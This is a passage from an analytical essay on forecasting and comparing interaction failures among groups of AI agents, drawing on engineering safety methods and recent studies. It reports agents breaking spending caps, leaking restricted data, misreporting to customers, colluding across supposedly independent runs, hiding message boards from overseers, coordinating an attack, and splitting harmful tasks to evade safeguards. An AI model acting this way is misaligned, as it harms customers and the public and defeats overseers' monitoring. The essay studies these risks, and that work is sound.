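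Leveson designed Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to cover accidents in which nothing fails as well as those in which something does. The analyst names the losses to prevent and draws a diagram showing who controls what and the feedback each controller gets. For every control action, the analyst asks when it would be dangerous to take it, omit it, take it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or too late. Finally, the analyst works out what could lead a controller to do any of these things.

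In the example, a $25 credit from the retention agent is dangerous if the support agent has already given one. The retention agent might give it anyway because it can't see the other credit, so the analyst would call for a shared record of payments. Asking about timing also reveals that if both agents check the record at the same moment, both will find it empty and pay, much as the slow Enactor at AWS acted on an outdated check. The record therefore has to reserve the money before either agent pays.

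The primer, which STPA's own developers wrote, says that STPA finds every cause the older methods find, and more. Comparisons don't all agree. In a trial that Leveson has cited, the Electric Power Research Institute had specialists apply several methods to one nuclear plant design, and only STPA found the scenario behind a real incident. But in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman and colleagues (2019) applied a failure-mode table and STPA to the same collision-avoidance system for cars and got similar results. The case for STPA therefore rests more on its logic, which is good, than on its measured record. According to the primer, few of the older methods have been evaluated scientifically either.

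Hazard analysis can identify a hazard, but not how often it will occur or whether the obvious repair will work. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) simulated a company much like the one above, with five service agents and a finance agent that reviewed larger requests. The service agents exceeded the shared cap in 47 of 60 runs, although they could look up earlier payments. Under stronger pressure to perform, they gave larger credits and checked the payment history less often. An analyst could have identified this hazard and recommended only a shared record, which these agents often ignored.

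### Testing combinations of settings

An engineer can also search for failures by testing combinations of settings. A system with ten settings, each with four possible values, has 4¹⁰ or 1,048,576 configurations, which is usually too many to test. But ten settings form only 45 pairs, and each pair can take 16 combinations of values, which makes 720 value pairs in total. Each test covers 45 of them, and a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them all. The engineer lists the settings and their values, and a program returns a short set of tests.

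The method works if most failures need only a few values to coincide. Kuhn, a computer scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), examined this with Wallace and Gallo in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), using failures in medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. A single value triggered 29% to 68% of the failures, depending on the system. Between 70% and 97% needed at most two values, and none needed more than six. The study covered only failures that had already been found, so it could have missed some that need a rarer combination of values. Still, it is good evidence that testing pairs and triples of values catches most faults in ordinary software.

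Passing a short list of tests is weak evidence that a group of AI agents is safe. A tester can choose each agent's model, tools and permissions, but not the messages that other agents will send it an hour later, so the combination that causes a failure may arise only during the run. The same settings can also produce different results, so a single pass doesn't show that a combination is safe. Repeating each of 30 tests 100 times would take 3,000 runs.

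Testing a setting at only four values can also miss a threshold, even in ordinary software. The cut in processing power that trapped the MongoDB database had to last 10 seconds, so a tester who tried cuts of 1, 3, 6 and 9 seconds could cover every pair of values and never see the failure.

### Running the whole system in simulation

A company has to run agents together to find out how they respond to one another over a long exchange. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025), which advises organizations that control all the agents involved, calls simulation "the workhorse of pre-deployment testing." The simulation places the real agents in an artificial environment, with the same instructions, tools, message systems and safeguards they will have in service. The company can then add agents, break a tool, reword an instruction or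 insert a faulty agent, and record how often each version fails and how each failure develops.

Rare failures can escape this kind of test. If 100 runs produce no failures, the company can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3%. At 10,000 tasks a day, a 3% rate would mean 300 failures a day. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend provoking failures, for example by giving agents contradictory goals or withholding information from some of them. Provoking failures reveals more kinds of failure, but it doesn't show how often they would occur in normal use.

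A simulation is also simpler than the world it represents. Agents may have fewer tools, tidier information and less time to adapt to one another than they would in real use. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor to allow for this. For example, a rate of 2% and a factor of 5 would give a forecast of 10%. This is sensible, but the factor depends on the tester's confidence in the simulation, and Reid and colleagues cite no data for calculating it. If the simulation produces no failures, the forecast is also zero, whatever the factor. In that case, a company should multiply the upper limit, such as the 3% above, instead of the observed rate.

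Results from one simulation may be a poor guide to results in another. Ma and colleagues tested ten models in each of five workflows, with 1,158 runs in total. Besides breaking the credit cap, agents gave restricted information to unauthorized people in 78% of runs and sent a contract to the wrong reviewer in 62%. In 25%, they misstated in the final email to a customer whether a discount had been approved or was even being considered. They also repeated a senior manager's false claim that an outside supplier had caused an incident. No model was the safest in all five workflows. Grok 4.3 had the best result on the discount, misstating its status in only 1 of 15 runs, but it disclosed restricted information in all 9 of its runs. The correlation between the models' rankings in two workflows averaged only 0.36. Some of the disagreement is due to chance because each model had so few runs, but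 a company that chose a model based on one workflow would be taking a considerable risk with the others.

Because no simulation is fully convincing, Reid and colleagues recommend four stages of testing:

1. Simple simulated scenarios give early clues about how the agents behave.
2. A sandbox adds realistic constraints but keeps the agents isolated from the real world.
3. A pilot puts them to work on a small scale, with extra human supervision.
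4. Full deployment continues with monitoring.

At each stage, the company compares what happens with what the previous stage led it to expect, and investigates any difference before moving to the next stage. This limits the harm from a wrong forecast, though it doesn't make the forecast more accurate. Reid and colleagues warn that the extra supervision in a pilot can hide coordination problems that appear once people supervise less. A small pilot can also miss failures that depend on scale, such as a retry loop.

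*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) proposes several warning signs for the monitoring stage, including the time an error takes to reach half the agents and the share of agents that have adopted a risky behavior. It leaves testing these measures to later work. The first measure would often come too late to be a warning, since half the agents would already have the error.

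Interaction failures are harder to predict when some of the agents belong to somebody else. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that one organization governs, systems in which several organizations share rules, and open environments with no central authority. A company can copy its own agents into a simulation, but it has to guess how a supplier's agents or a stranger's will behave. The 2026 report lists multi-agent evaluation among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill.

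### Forecasting overload

Engineers can make more precise predictions when they know the mechanism behind a failure. Isaacs and colleagues built tools for metastable failures, which are overloads that continue after their trigger is gone. An engineer describes in a few lines how fast a service works, how long its queue can get, how long clients wait and how often they retry. The tools model everything else the service does as a delay.

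The quickest tool is a mathematical model that tracks only the number of requests in the queue and the number waiting to retry. In seconds or less, it shows which combinations of the two tend to shrink and which tend to grow, so an engineer can check thousands of configurations. A more detailed simulation then tests the interesting ones in minutes. An emulator, which runs on real cloud machines but sleeps instead of doing the work, takes hours. Stress tests on the real service come last because they cost the most.

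In their example, a server can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Clients wait 5 seconds and retry up to five times. The model showed a tipping point at about 40 requests in the queue and 30 waiting to retry. It predicted that the service would probably stay stuck after an overload if the queue could hold 150 requests, and should recover if it could hold only 35. The researchers then simulated ten minutes of 15 requests a second, and both predictions were right.

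Most of the difference follows from simple arithmetic. At 10 requests a second, the server takes 15 seconds to clear a full queue of 150, but clients wait only 5 seconds, so every answer arrives too late. A full queue of 35 clears in 3.5 seconds, so the server turns more requests away but answers the ones it accepts in time.

The emulator also got stuck with the longer queue, although retries made up a 20% higher share of its requests than in the simulation. The mathematical model is less dependable because it replaces individual timers and retry counts with averages. Its numbers become less accurate as retries multiply the work, which is when an engineer most needs them. Isaacs and colleagues use the model to decide where to look, and say that operators trust only a stress test on the real system.

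Their method is the best example of an interaction failure that engineers can forecast, because it gives specific conditions that a test can confirm or refute. By May 2025, they had simulated up to three dependent services and were applying the tools to existing ones at AWS, aiming to rule out metastable failures across the company. Five months later, EC2's lease system got stuck in a metastable failure. AWS's account of the outage does not say whether anyone had modeled that system, so the outage may reflect the method's limited coverage rather than a wrong forecast.

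To predict interaction failures among AI agents, an engineer would also need the agents to follow a fixed retry rule, which Anthropic's agents at the job queue did not have. The engineer could measure how agents respond to refusals, but would have to repeat the measurement whenever the model or its instructions changed.

### Comparing a group with one agent

Most research on AI teams uses a simpler measure, the gap between a team's result and a single agent's. If one agent completes 60% of a set of tasks and a team completes 50%, the gap is −10 percentage points. The comparison is fair only if the agent and the team have the same information, tools and computing budget.

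Researchers can also compare a group's measured success rate with a forecast based on how reliably each agent does its own step. Suppose four agents work in sequence and each does its step correctly 95% of the time. If their errors are independent and any error ruins the result, the team should succeed 0.95⁴ of the time, or about 81%. If it succeeds only 70% of the time, the 11-point gap could come from the way the agents work together or from a mistake in the forecast, such as assuming that the errors are independent. If it succeeds 81% of the time, the forecast accounts for the result, even if one agent working alone would have succeeded 90% of the time. The comparison with a single agent therefore shows how much performance is lost by dividing the work, and the forecast shows how much of that loss could have been calculated beforehand.

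Interaction can have an effect even when the average gap is zero, because gains on some tasks can cancel losses on others. The gap also depends on what the test measures. Anderson cites an Anthropic result in which groups of agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as single agents with the same token budget. He expects coordination to matter more in a real attack, where acting on many fronts at once leaves defenders less time to respond.

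These gaps come from running the group, so by themselves they are measurements and not forecasts. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to predict the results of teams that they had not yet tested. (This is not the Kim whose group compared different models' wrong answers.) They ran nine models on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and programming. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team:

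- independent agents, whose answers a program simply puts together
- a centralized team, in which a lead agent assigns the work and checks it
- a decentralized team, whose members debate with one another
- a hybrid, with a lead agent and some direct contact between members

Teams did far better than single agents on some tasks and far worse on others. On financial analysis, centralized teams raised the success rate from 35% to 63%, because agents could research filings, news and operations in parallel. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, using independent agents lowered the success rate from 57% to 17%. Each step in that task depends on the one before, and teams used much of their budget on steps that didn't need a separate agent, such as looking up a recipe. Averaged over all tasks and teams, the relative change in performance from using a team instead of a single agent was −0.3%.

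Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to 260 combinations of model, task and team, and tested it on combinations they had held back. It predicted the best structure 87% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice and 54% for a formula based only on the model's ability. It was much worse at predicting the success rate, accounting for only about 37% of the variation. A version with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents accounted for 36%, so the other sixteen terms, including all those for coordination, added about one percentage point.

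The 87% also applies to familiar sets of tasks, since the formula had already been fitted to other results from them. Kim and colleagues ran a harder test on the web research tasks, using three newer models that were all slightly more capable than any in the original data. The three had the same general ability score, so the formula gave the same forecast for each.

| Structure | Forecast success | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
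|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 52% | 45% | 36% | 34% |
| Independent | 41% | 35% | 40% | 36% |
| Centralized | 48% | 48% | 44% | 48% |
| Decentralized | 50% | 48% | 50% | 40% |
| Hybrid | 56% | 39% | 44% | 40% |

The formula's average error was under 8 percentage points, but it predicted that the hybrid would be the best structure for all three models, and the hybrid was never the best. It also predicted that single agents would beat centralized and decentralized teams, when both kinds of team did better with every model. Only three of the table's twelve forecasts about whether a team would do better or worse than one agent were right. For deciding whether to use a team with a new model, the formula was therefore less accurate than a coin toss, though twelve forecasts about one set of tasks is a small sample.

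A simpler finding held up better. Adding agents tended not to help once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This rule matched 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task set in programming and command-line work. It has exceptions, such as office tasks on which single agents succeeded 63% of the time and decentralized teams did slightly better. But to use the rule, a company only has to test one agent before building a team.

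Kim and colleagues also report how much each structure amplifies errors. The figure of 17.2 for independent agents estimates the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on the tokens used in each run. It does not mean that independent agents failed 17 times as often as a single agent. The share of tasks that failed changed much less. The last column below divides each team's overall failure rate by the single agent's.

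| Structure | Reported error amplification | Failed tasks relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralized | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 1.03 |
| Centralized | 4.4 | 1.01 |

Kim and colleagues put the ratio for failed tasks at about 1.1 to 1.3, which is slightly higher than these overall rates imply but far below 17. They attribute the high figure for independent agents to errors that spread unchecked. This explanation is strange because independent agents exchange no messages, and the same study found no coordination failures among them. The reported amplification also did not help predict success on its own. The figures give some support to having a lead agent check the work, but they are poor evidence of how far errors spread between agents.

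### Naming the responsible agent

Forecasters learn from earlier failures, so they need to know what caused them. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, explain that an early mistake can pass through many rounds of messages and cause other mistakes that hide it. As the records get longer, people can no longer search them by hand.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, which contains records of failures from 127 multi-agent systems. People marked the agent most responsible for each failure and the step at which it went wrong, and language models then tried to identify both. The best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2%. Those models are now old, but *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the main problem was the benchmark rather than the models,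 because it accepts only one answer when a failure can have several reasonable explanations. The paper recommends collecting explanations from different models.

At the company with the $40 cap, for example, removing either $25 credit would have kept the customer under the cap, so each agent's payment was necessary for the loss. Blaming the agent that paid last would make responsibility depend on the order of the two payments. The lack of a rule about the shared total explains the loss better than either agent's conduct does.

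Planting the error is another way to get a definite answer. *ReCast* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, which Liu and colleagues built by inserting one error into each successful run and keeping only the runs that then failed. This produced 12,326 failures with a known cause. Some of the planted errors involve coordination, but each still has one responsible agent and one decisive step. A high score would therefore show that a model can trace a mistake through a group of agents, but not that it can recognize a failure in which no agent made a mistake.

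Ma and colleagues instead had an auditing agent look for the point where agents' actions combined to break a company rule. In 100 records, it found all 44 failures that the researchers had selected for the test. It also reported problems in 33 of the other 56 records. Some of these were real failures, because the auditor could report any kind of failure and the researchers had labeled only one kind in each workflow. But a company would need people to sort them from the false alarms. The results also depended on the model used as the auditor. Grok 4.20 found only 18 of the 44 failures with the same instructions.

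Another agent used the diagnoses to repair the five workflows, and the original failures then occurred in only 3 of 100 new runs. All 20 runs of the repaired credit workflow stayed under the cap. Audits of the new runs found 30 other problems. The researchers judged 14 to be related interaction risks, 14 to be ordinary operational failures, and 2 to be unproven. The auditor needed the company's written policies to succeed, because without the $40 rule it would have seen two agents making permitted payments.

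### The record of forecasts

Some researchers predicted the general kinds of failure that later happened. According to Bisconti and colleagues' summary, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divided failures between agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The paper also warned that a group of agents could develop dangerous abilities or goals that no single member had. Anderson argues that later events confirmed these warnings. In 2026, a group of OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across runs that were supposed to be independent.

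The warnings deserve some credit because they came before the incidents, when many developers were still testing agents one at a time. But miscoordination, conflict and collusion together cover almost anything that can go wrong in a group, so some later event was likely to fit. The warnings also had no probabilities or deadlines, so a reader can count the ones that came true but can't count the others as wrong, because they may still come true.

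Anderson points out that *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* had described attacks that split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces, as the GTG-1002 hackers later did with Claude. This narrower warning is more impressive because it described a specific mechanism, which a developer could have built a test for without knowing who would attack or when.

Anderson cites no forecast of which companies would be involved in any of these events, when they would happen or how they would unfold. For most purposes, that detail isn't essential, since an engineer can shorten a risky queue without knowing the date of the next surge. Developers lacked a forecast at an intermediate level of detail, covering which systems were vulnerable, under what conditions and how often they would fail.

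Developers have published few tests that could be used to forecast interaction failures. In August 2026, Anderson found only two examples in system cards, the reports that developers release with new models. One, in the card for Claude Opus 5, was a set of basic tests of what groups of agents can do. The other was Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses. A developer could go further by stating, before each release, how often it expects groups of its agents to coordinate without permission in a fixed set of simulations and in a pilot. Anyone could then compare the forecast with what happened.

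## Whether interaction failures are more dangerous

The agents that paid invoices made the same number of errors on average whether they failed separately or together, but the errors overwhelmed the staff only when they happened at the same time. An average is therefore not enough to compare the dangers of component failures and interaction failures. The danger of a failure depends on how often it happens, how much harm it does, how long people take to notice it, and how hard it is to recover from it and establish who or what was responsible. Component failures seem to be more common. Interaction failures are often harder to notice and trace, though there are exceptions, and the evidence is divided on which kind does more harm.

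### Frequency

Perrow's figures suggest that system accidents are a small minority of accidents. *Book Review*, a set of course notes on his 1984 book, puts the number of event reports from US nuclear plants at roughly 3,000 a year. Perrow estimated that 90% described incidents, which affected only a single part or a unit such as a steam generator, and 10% described accidents, which disrupted a larger subsystem or the whole plant. He thought that perhaps 5% to 10% of the accidents were system accidents, or 15 to 30 a year, compared with at least 270 component failure accidents. In *Accidents, Normal*, he calls component failure accidents "vastly more frequent."

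Perrow's figures are estimates that depend on his definitions. He counts an accident as a component failure even if several parts failed, as long as designers had anticipated the sequence. His system accidents also begin with failures, so a loss like the Mars Polar Lander's, in which arguably no part failed, fits neither category. His figures therefore leave out some interaction failures and count others as component failures.

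*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known count of failures among AI agents. It sorts the failures in 1,642 records of multi-agent runs into 14 types under three headings. About 44% of the failures came under system design, 32% under misalignment between agents, and 24% under verification, meaning the agents did not properly check the result.

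The 32% share depends heavily on how interaction failures are defined. It includes cases where an agent's actions don't match its own reasoning (13.2%) or where an agent drifts away from the task (7.4%), and both could happen to an agent working alone. It also leaves out some verification failures that happen because one agent relies on another to check.

| What counts as an interaction failure | Share of failures |
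|---|---|
| Failures between agents, without the two types a lone agent could also produce | Under 12% |
| All failures listed as misalignment between agents | 32% |
| The same, plus all verification failures | 56% |

The last row is probably too generous, because a lone agent can also forget to check its work. The count is also based on models that are now old. Every record came from a multi-agent system, so the count can't show whether teams fail more often than single agents.

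Newer studies that use the same 14 types suggest that no single percentage will hold for all systems. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) examined agents that could consult a stronger model. On a benchmark of software repairs, verification failures were common under every arrangement. When the agent did not decide for itself when to consult, many failures between agents also appeared, mostly because the agent ignored the advice. On a second benchmark, agents ignored advice much less often. The study also notes that several types of failure cannot occur unless agents communicate.

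*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied teams of agents that each keep private information. Some of their failures have no equivalent in the earlier list, such as never discovering that another agent has a needed ability. Three types from that list, including losing a shared conversation's history, don't arise in these teams.

Interaction failures may make up a larger share of big losses than of all losses. For example, metastable failures caused at least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages in one decade, a much higher share than Perrow's 5% to 10%.

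### Severity

In a passage reproduced in *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022), Perrow grants that system accidents are rare but finds little comfort in this if they can cause catastrophes. So the question is whether interaction makes very large losses more likely.

Blackouts provide some of the best data. Their sizes have a heavy tail, meaning very large blackouts are much more common than they would be if sizes followed a bell curve. Researchers often describe such a tail with a power law, in which the chance that an event is at least as large as x is proportional to x^−(τ − 1). A lower τ means a heavier tail. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (Hartmann, Deng and colleagues, 2023) lists earlier estimates of τ, including 1.3 to 2.0 for North America, 1.6 for New Zealand and 1.8 for China.

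If τ is 1.6, raising the size threshold tenfold leaves about a quarter as many blackouts, because 10^−0.6 is about 0.25. Blackouts that are ten times as large but a quarter as common do 2.5 times as much harm in total. A few large blackouts therefore account for most of the harm, and several quiet years are weak evidence that the next will be quiet.

Cascades can produce a tail like this. *Robustness of Power-law Behavior in Cascading Failure Models* (2016) describes a model in which each failed power line shifts load onto the others. The same kind of branching calculation gives the number of failures in this model and the number of errors that spread between agents. At a critical load, each failure causes one more on average, and τ is 1.5. In a simple version of the calculation, about 8% of cascades at this load reach at least 100 failures, and 0.8% reach 10,000. If each failure causes 0.5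 more on average, practically none reach 100.

But a heavy tail doesn't prove a cascade occurred. Hartmann and colleagues collected records of outages that grid operators attributed to individual component failures, and left out blackouts. The energy lost and the length of the outages still had heavy tails. They suggest that the long outages may reflect how operators allocate maintenance crews, though they also found signs that some outages were related.

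*Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) proposes another explanation. City populations also follow a power law, and in the United States its exponent is very close to the one for the number of customers affected by blackouts. Even a simple fault causes a large blackout if it cuts off a large city. The power law may also describe only the largest blackouts. In *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009), it fit only the largest 15% of events when measured by energy not supplied, and fewer than 10% when measured by power lost. The blackout data are therefore weak evidence that interaction causes very large losses, though they still justify preparing for them.

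The worst industrial disasters don't settle whether interaction failures are more dangerous, either. MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000), a review of Perrow's updated book, said that Bhopal, Chernobyl, Challenger and the Exxon Valdez had "borne out perfectly" his warnings about complexity and tight coupling. Perrow disagreed, writing in *Accidents, Normal* that none of the four was truly a system accident, because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes.

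The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 after a seal in one of its booster rockets failed in cold weather, killing all seven people on board. Perrow estimates that the 1984 gas leak at the Bhopal chemical plant killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. Three Mile Island, his main example of a system accident, caused no known deaths. A single worn part can also cause a fatal accident. In 2000, Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed after the threads of a nut in its tail failed because of poor maintenance, killing all 88 people on board.

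Perrow argues that a catastrophe requires certain surroundings as well as an accident. At a chemical plant, these include a large amount of poison, wind in the wrong direction, and people living nearby who get no warning. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 releases in 20 years that had the same catastrophic potential but happened under luckier conditions. The severity of an accident therefore depends heavily on what the system contains and who is near it, so a single faulty valve on a tank of poison can be more dangerous than a complex interaction among agents that write short stories.

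His case for abandoning or redesigning some technologies requires only that system accidents can't be eliminated and that one of them, in a system such as a nuclear plant, could be catastrophic. System accidents don't have to be worse on average for his argument to work.

Anderson gives a reason to expect greater harm from groups of AI agents than from single agents. An agent with an ambitious goal is less likely to succeed alone, so it has more reason to recruit others, and the groups that form will tend to have ambitious goals. In the attack on Hugging Face, agents mostly looked for others after getting stuck, and the methods they shared helped them carry out an attack that might otherwise have failed. But the group only wanted the answers to its evaluation, and Anderson calls the incident mixed evidence for his argument.

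### Time to detect

A program that crashes usually leaves an error message, but a group of agents can fail without leaving one because each agent finishes its own task. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tools for testing multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often completed without any clear error signal. In the case of the online shop's lost discount, both agents would report success, and the shop might first hear of the problem from a customer.

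People can also see that something is wrong without understanding it. Perrow writes that the interactions in a system accident are usually incomprehensible for some critical period. At Three Mile Island, a control panel light showed that a relief valve had received the signal to close, but the valve stayed stuck open for 140 minutes. The reactor lost about a third of its cooling water. Perrow credits the insight that saved the rest of the core to someone who arrived about two hours into the accident.

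Broken parts can be as hard to notice as interaction failures. At the Indian Point 2 nuclear plant in New York in 1980, one drainage pump had a blown fuse, the other had a stuck float, and 100,000 gallons of water collected in the building. For several days, staff assumed that a high-water warning light was faulty. An interaction caused AWS's 2025 outage, but AWS traced it to DNS in 50 minutes.

Detection seems to depend mostly on whether anyone is watching for the right thing. AWS monitors whether customers can reach its database, while the shop had no check comparing its prices with the discounts it had promised. Interaction failures are somewhat harder to detect because engineers tend to put alarms on individual parts. A problem can also return if nobody recognizes it the first time. OpenAI cleared its agents' first hidden message board without realizing what it was, and the agents later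 created another.

### Recovery

The shop's rounding agent was not broken, so replacing it, as a mechanic would replace a worn-out pump, would not help. A fresh copy would overwrite the next discount too. To fix the problem, someone has to find out what happened between the agents and then change how they affect each other.

Tight coupling makes this harder, because operators then depend mainly on safeguards that designers provided in advance. Operators can still improvise to some extent. At Three Mile Island, they kept the coolant moving with two pumps that weren't designed to cool the core. One soon failed, but the other ran for days, until the coolant could circulate naturally.

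Attempts to recover can also start new interactions. Perrow describes the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis, which scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi River. Oil leaked into the pump room and from there into the hot engine room, where it caught fire. The crew sprayed water, which spread the oil. When trained firefighters later opened a door, they set off a series of explosions. They concluded that the oil was producing explosive gas and stopped fighting the fire in that part of the ship. The explosions had come from three small gas tanks, stored just inside the door until they could be exchanged for full ones.

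Interaction failures often leave the parts undamaged, so service can return quickly. A five-second pause steadied the E-mini in the Flash Crash, and restarting some machines cleared AWS's jammed queues. Agents may even stop a conflict themselves, as in the 98% of Mythos 5 runs that ended in a truce. Physical damage can take much longer to repair. According to Hartmann and colleagues, power companies can correct most unplanned faults within hours, but a major fault may need special equipment or staff and last more than a day. However, an interaction failure can happen again after service returns if no one has worked out its cause.

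### Responsibility

People agree fairly well on where a group of agents went wrong, at least when given clear instructions. For *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators with software experience read records of failed multi-agent runs and marked the earliest step at which a repair could help. All three chose the same step in 74% of cases, and at least two did in 96%. They agreed less about the main type of failure, scoring 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

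Agreeing on where to repair a system doesn't settle who was responsible, as the example of the two agents that broke the $40 cap shows. Language models can't yet reliably replace human annotators. In *MAESTRO*, models that judged the same answers disagreed about why the runs had failed.

Responsibility for a broken part can be unclear too. In 1966, part of the Fermi reactor near Detroit melted because a loose piece of zirconium had blocked the flow of coolant. Builders had added the metal as a safety device because a safety committee insisted on it, and it did not appear on the blueprints. Some later analyses suggested operator error, even though the operators had no clear procedure for such an event. Perrow classes this as a component failure accident.

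He also argues that investigators have an interest in blaming operators, because the company then only has to train or replace people, whereas blaming the design could mean an expensive overhaul. But a company can also have an incentive to blame an interaction failure, since attributing a loss to an unlucky combination of events may let it avoid admitting that anyone should have prevented it.

### Whether careful organizations can prevent them

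Perrow's argument depends on his claim that some system accidents are unavoidable. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, challenged this by studying organizations that did dangerous work with few serious accidents, such as US air traffic control and the Navy's aircraft carriers. The researchers attributed the good records to a shared commitment to safety, constant training, learning from mistakes, backups, and a culture that let people close to a problem act on it. Such organizations became known as high-reliability organizations.

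In 1993, the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses involving US nuclear weapons. *Accidents, Normal* reports that he found high-reliability theory inadequate. Rivalry between groups had made training ineffective, and organizations often failed to learn from accidents or drew the wrong lessons. Like Leveson, Sagan also had doubts about redundancy. Perrow, who wrote that account, is not a neutral judge, since Sagan's verdict favored his theory. The United States never had an accidental nuclear explosion. The near misses are good evidence that the safeguards were weaker than people believed, but they can't show that a disaster was inevitable.

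Dulac and colleagues criticize both sides. They argue that the Berkeley group's examples were neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Separation rules give air traffic controllers time to correct a mistake, and a carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its planes. The safety of such systems supports Perrow's advice to loosen coupling and does little to show that good management can make up for tight coupling. Carrier landings also have a higher accident rate than many other risky activities.

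They object that Perrow treats redundancy as the only engineering remedy. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material, simplify a design or separate its parts, and these changes often reduce complexity. Some protections work even when nobody has predicted the accident. A ship's designers can provide lifeboats without knowing every way it could sink. This position is the most convincing of the three because it accepts that analysts will miss some interactions without accepting that the resulting harm is unavoidable. A spending limit that a bank enforces on a company's entire group of agents would similarly cap the loss, whatever the agents did to one another.

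### When interaction protects

Agents can also find problems together that they would miss separately. Anthropic gave 45 agents their own virtual machines and a shared forum, and asked them to find security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic had other agents work independently on separate sections of the code.

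With the model Mythos Preview, the coordinated group found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. That is about 102,000 tokens per vulnerability for the group and 310,000 for the independent agents. But roughly half of the vulnerabilities the group found were outside the core code, and the independent agents had not been told to look there. Within the core code, the two used a similar number of tokens per vulnerability.

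Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared on both lists. The group missed 9 that the independent agents found, so a developer who wanted to fix as many as possible would use both methods. The experiment doesn't show how much the group gained from interaction, because its members could choose where to search and the independent agents could not. A fairer baseline would let independent agents search anywhere. Anthropic notes that bug hunting suits a group because one agent's missed bug doesn't undermine another's work.

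It is less clear how well agents correct one another when their work is connected. Cemri and colleagues improved one system's results by 15.6% by adding a step that checked the work, and one agent in *Agents of Chaos* warned another about a manipulative researcher. But *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes failures among agents that were estimating probabilities. In one case, criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another, agents at the end of a chain gave a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. These are single cases, so they show that mutual correction can fail but not how often it does.

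### Groups that act less ethically than one agent

The teams in *Worse Together* were less effective than a single coordinator. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), groups did better than single agents at the assigned task but behaved less ethically.

The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, used 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with ethical behavior. Ten were consulting projects modeled on cases in which US regulators had punished companies for offenses such as discriminatory lending. Agents with roles like research director and cost analyst exchanged emails and wrote a proposal for the client. In the other two tasks, a team of programming agents built software. One task was to build a news recommender, where false stories drew more views. The other was to build a system for deciding which intensive-care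 patients to treat for sepsis, where treatment cost eight times as much as discharge. The researchers also gave all 12 tasks to a single agent. For the consulting projects, they told it to simulate a discussion among the same roles.

Groups of Opus 4.1 agents scored higher on the business goals than single agents did, and lower on ethics. Single agents refused more of the consulting projects, but refusals explained only about 22% of the difference in ethics scores on those projects. Human raters, who did not know which proposals came from groups, gave the single agents' proposals an average of 0.72 out of 1 for ethics and the groups' proposals 0.38.

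Transcripts suggest two explanations. Agents with a narrow job, such as making financial projections, tended not to consider the ethics of the whole project. Agents that did raise concerns often got no reply, and their colleagues then stopped emailing them. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent approved the proposal despite having written a more balanced algorithm. These explanations are plausible, but they come from reading transcripts, not from an experiment that changed one factor at a time.

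Results with a newer model, Opus 4.5, were much better on two of the three kinds of task. The table shows how far groups scored below single agents on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| News recommender | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |

Sonnet 4 had gaps about as large as Opus 4.1's, while OpenAI's GPT models mostly had none. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in a group. Working in a group therefore does not always make models act less ethically, but a developer who tested only single agents would not have known which models and tasks had the problem.

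In the two programming tasks, nobody could fully achieve both the business and ethical goals, so a team that got better at the business goal would tend to do worse on the ethical one. The lower ethics scores could therefore partly reflect greater skill at the assigned goal, but the harm to misinformed readers or untreated patients would be just as great.

### What incident records leave out

Published incidents are a poor guide to how dangerous each kind of failure is, because people write about failures that are large or surprising. Suppose an industry has 1,000 component failures and 50 interaction failures a year. If companies publish reports on 1% of the component failures and 20% of the interaction failures, readers will see ten of each. Interaction will seem to cause half of all failures, although it causes less than 5%.

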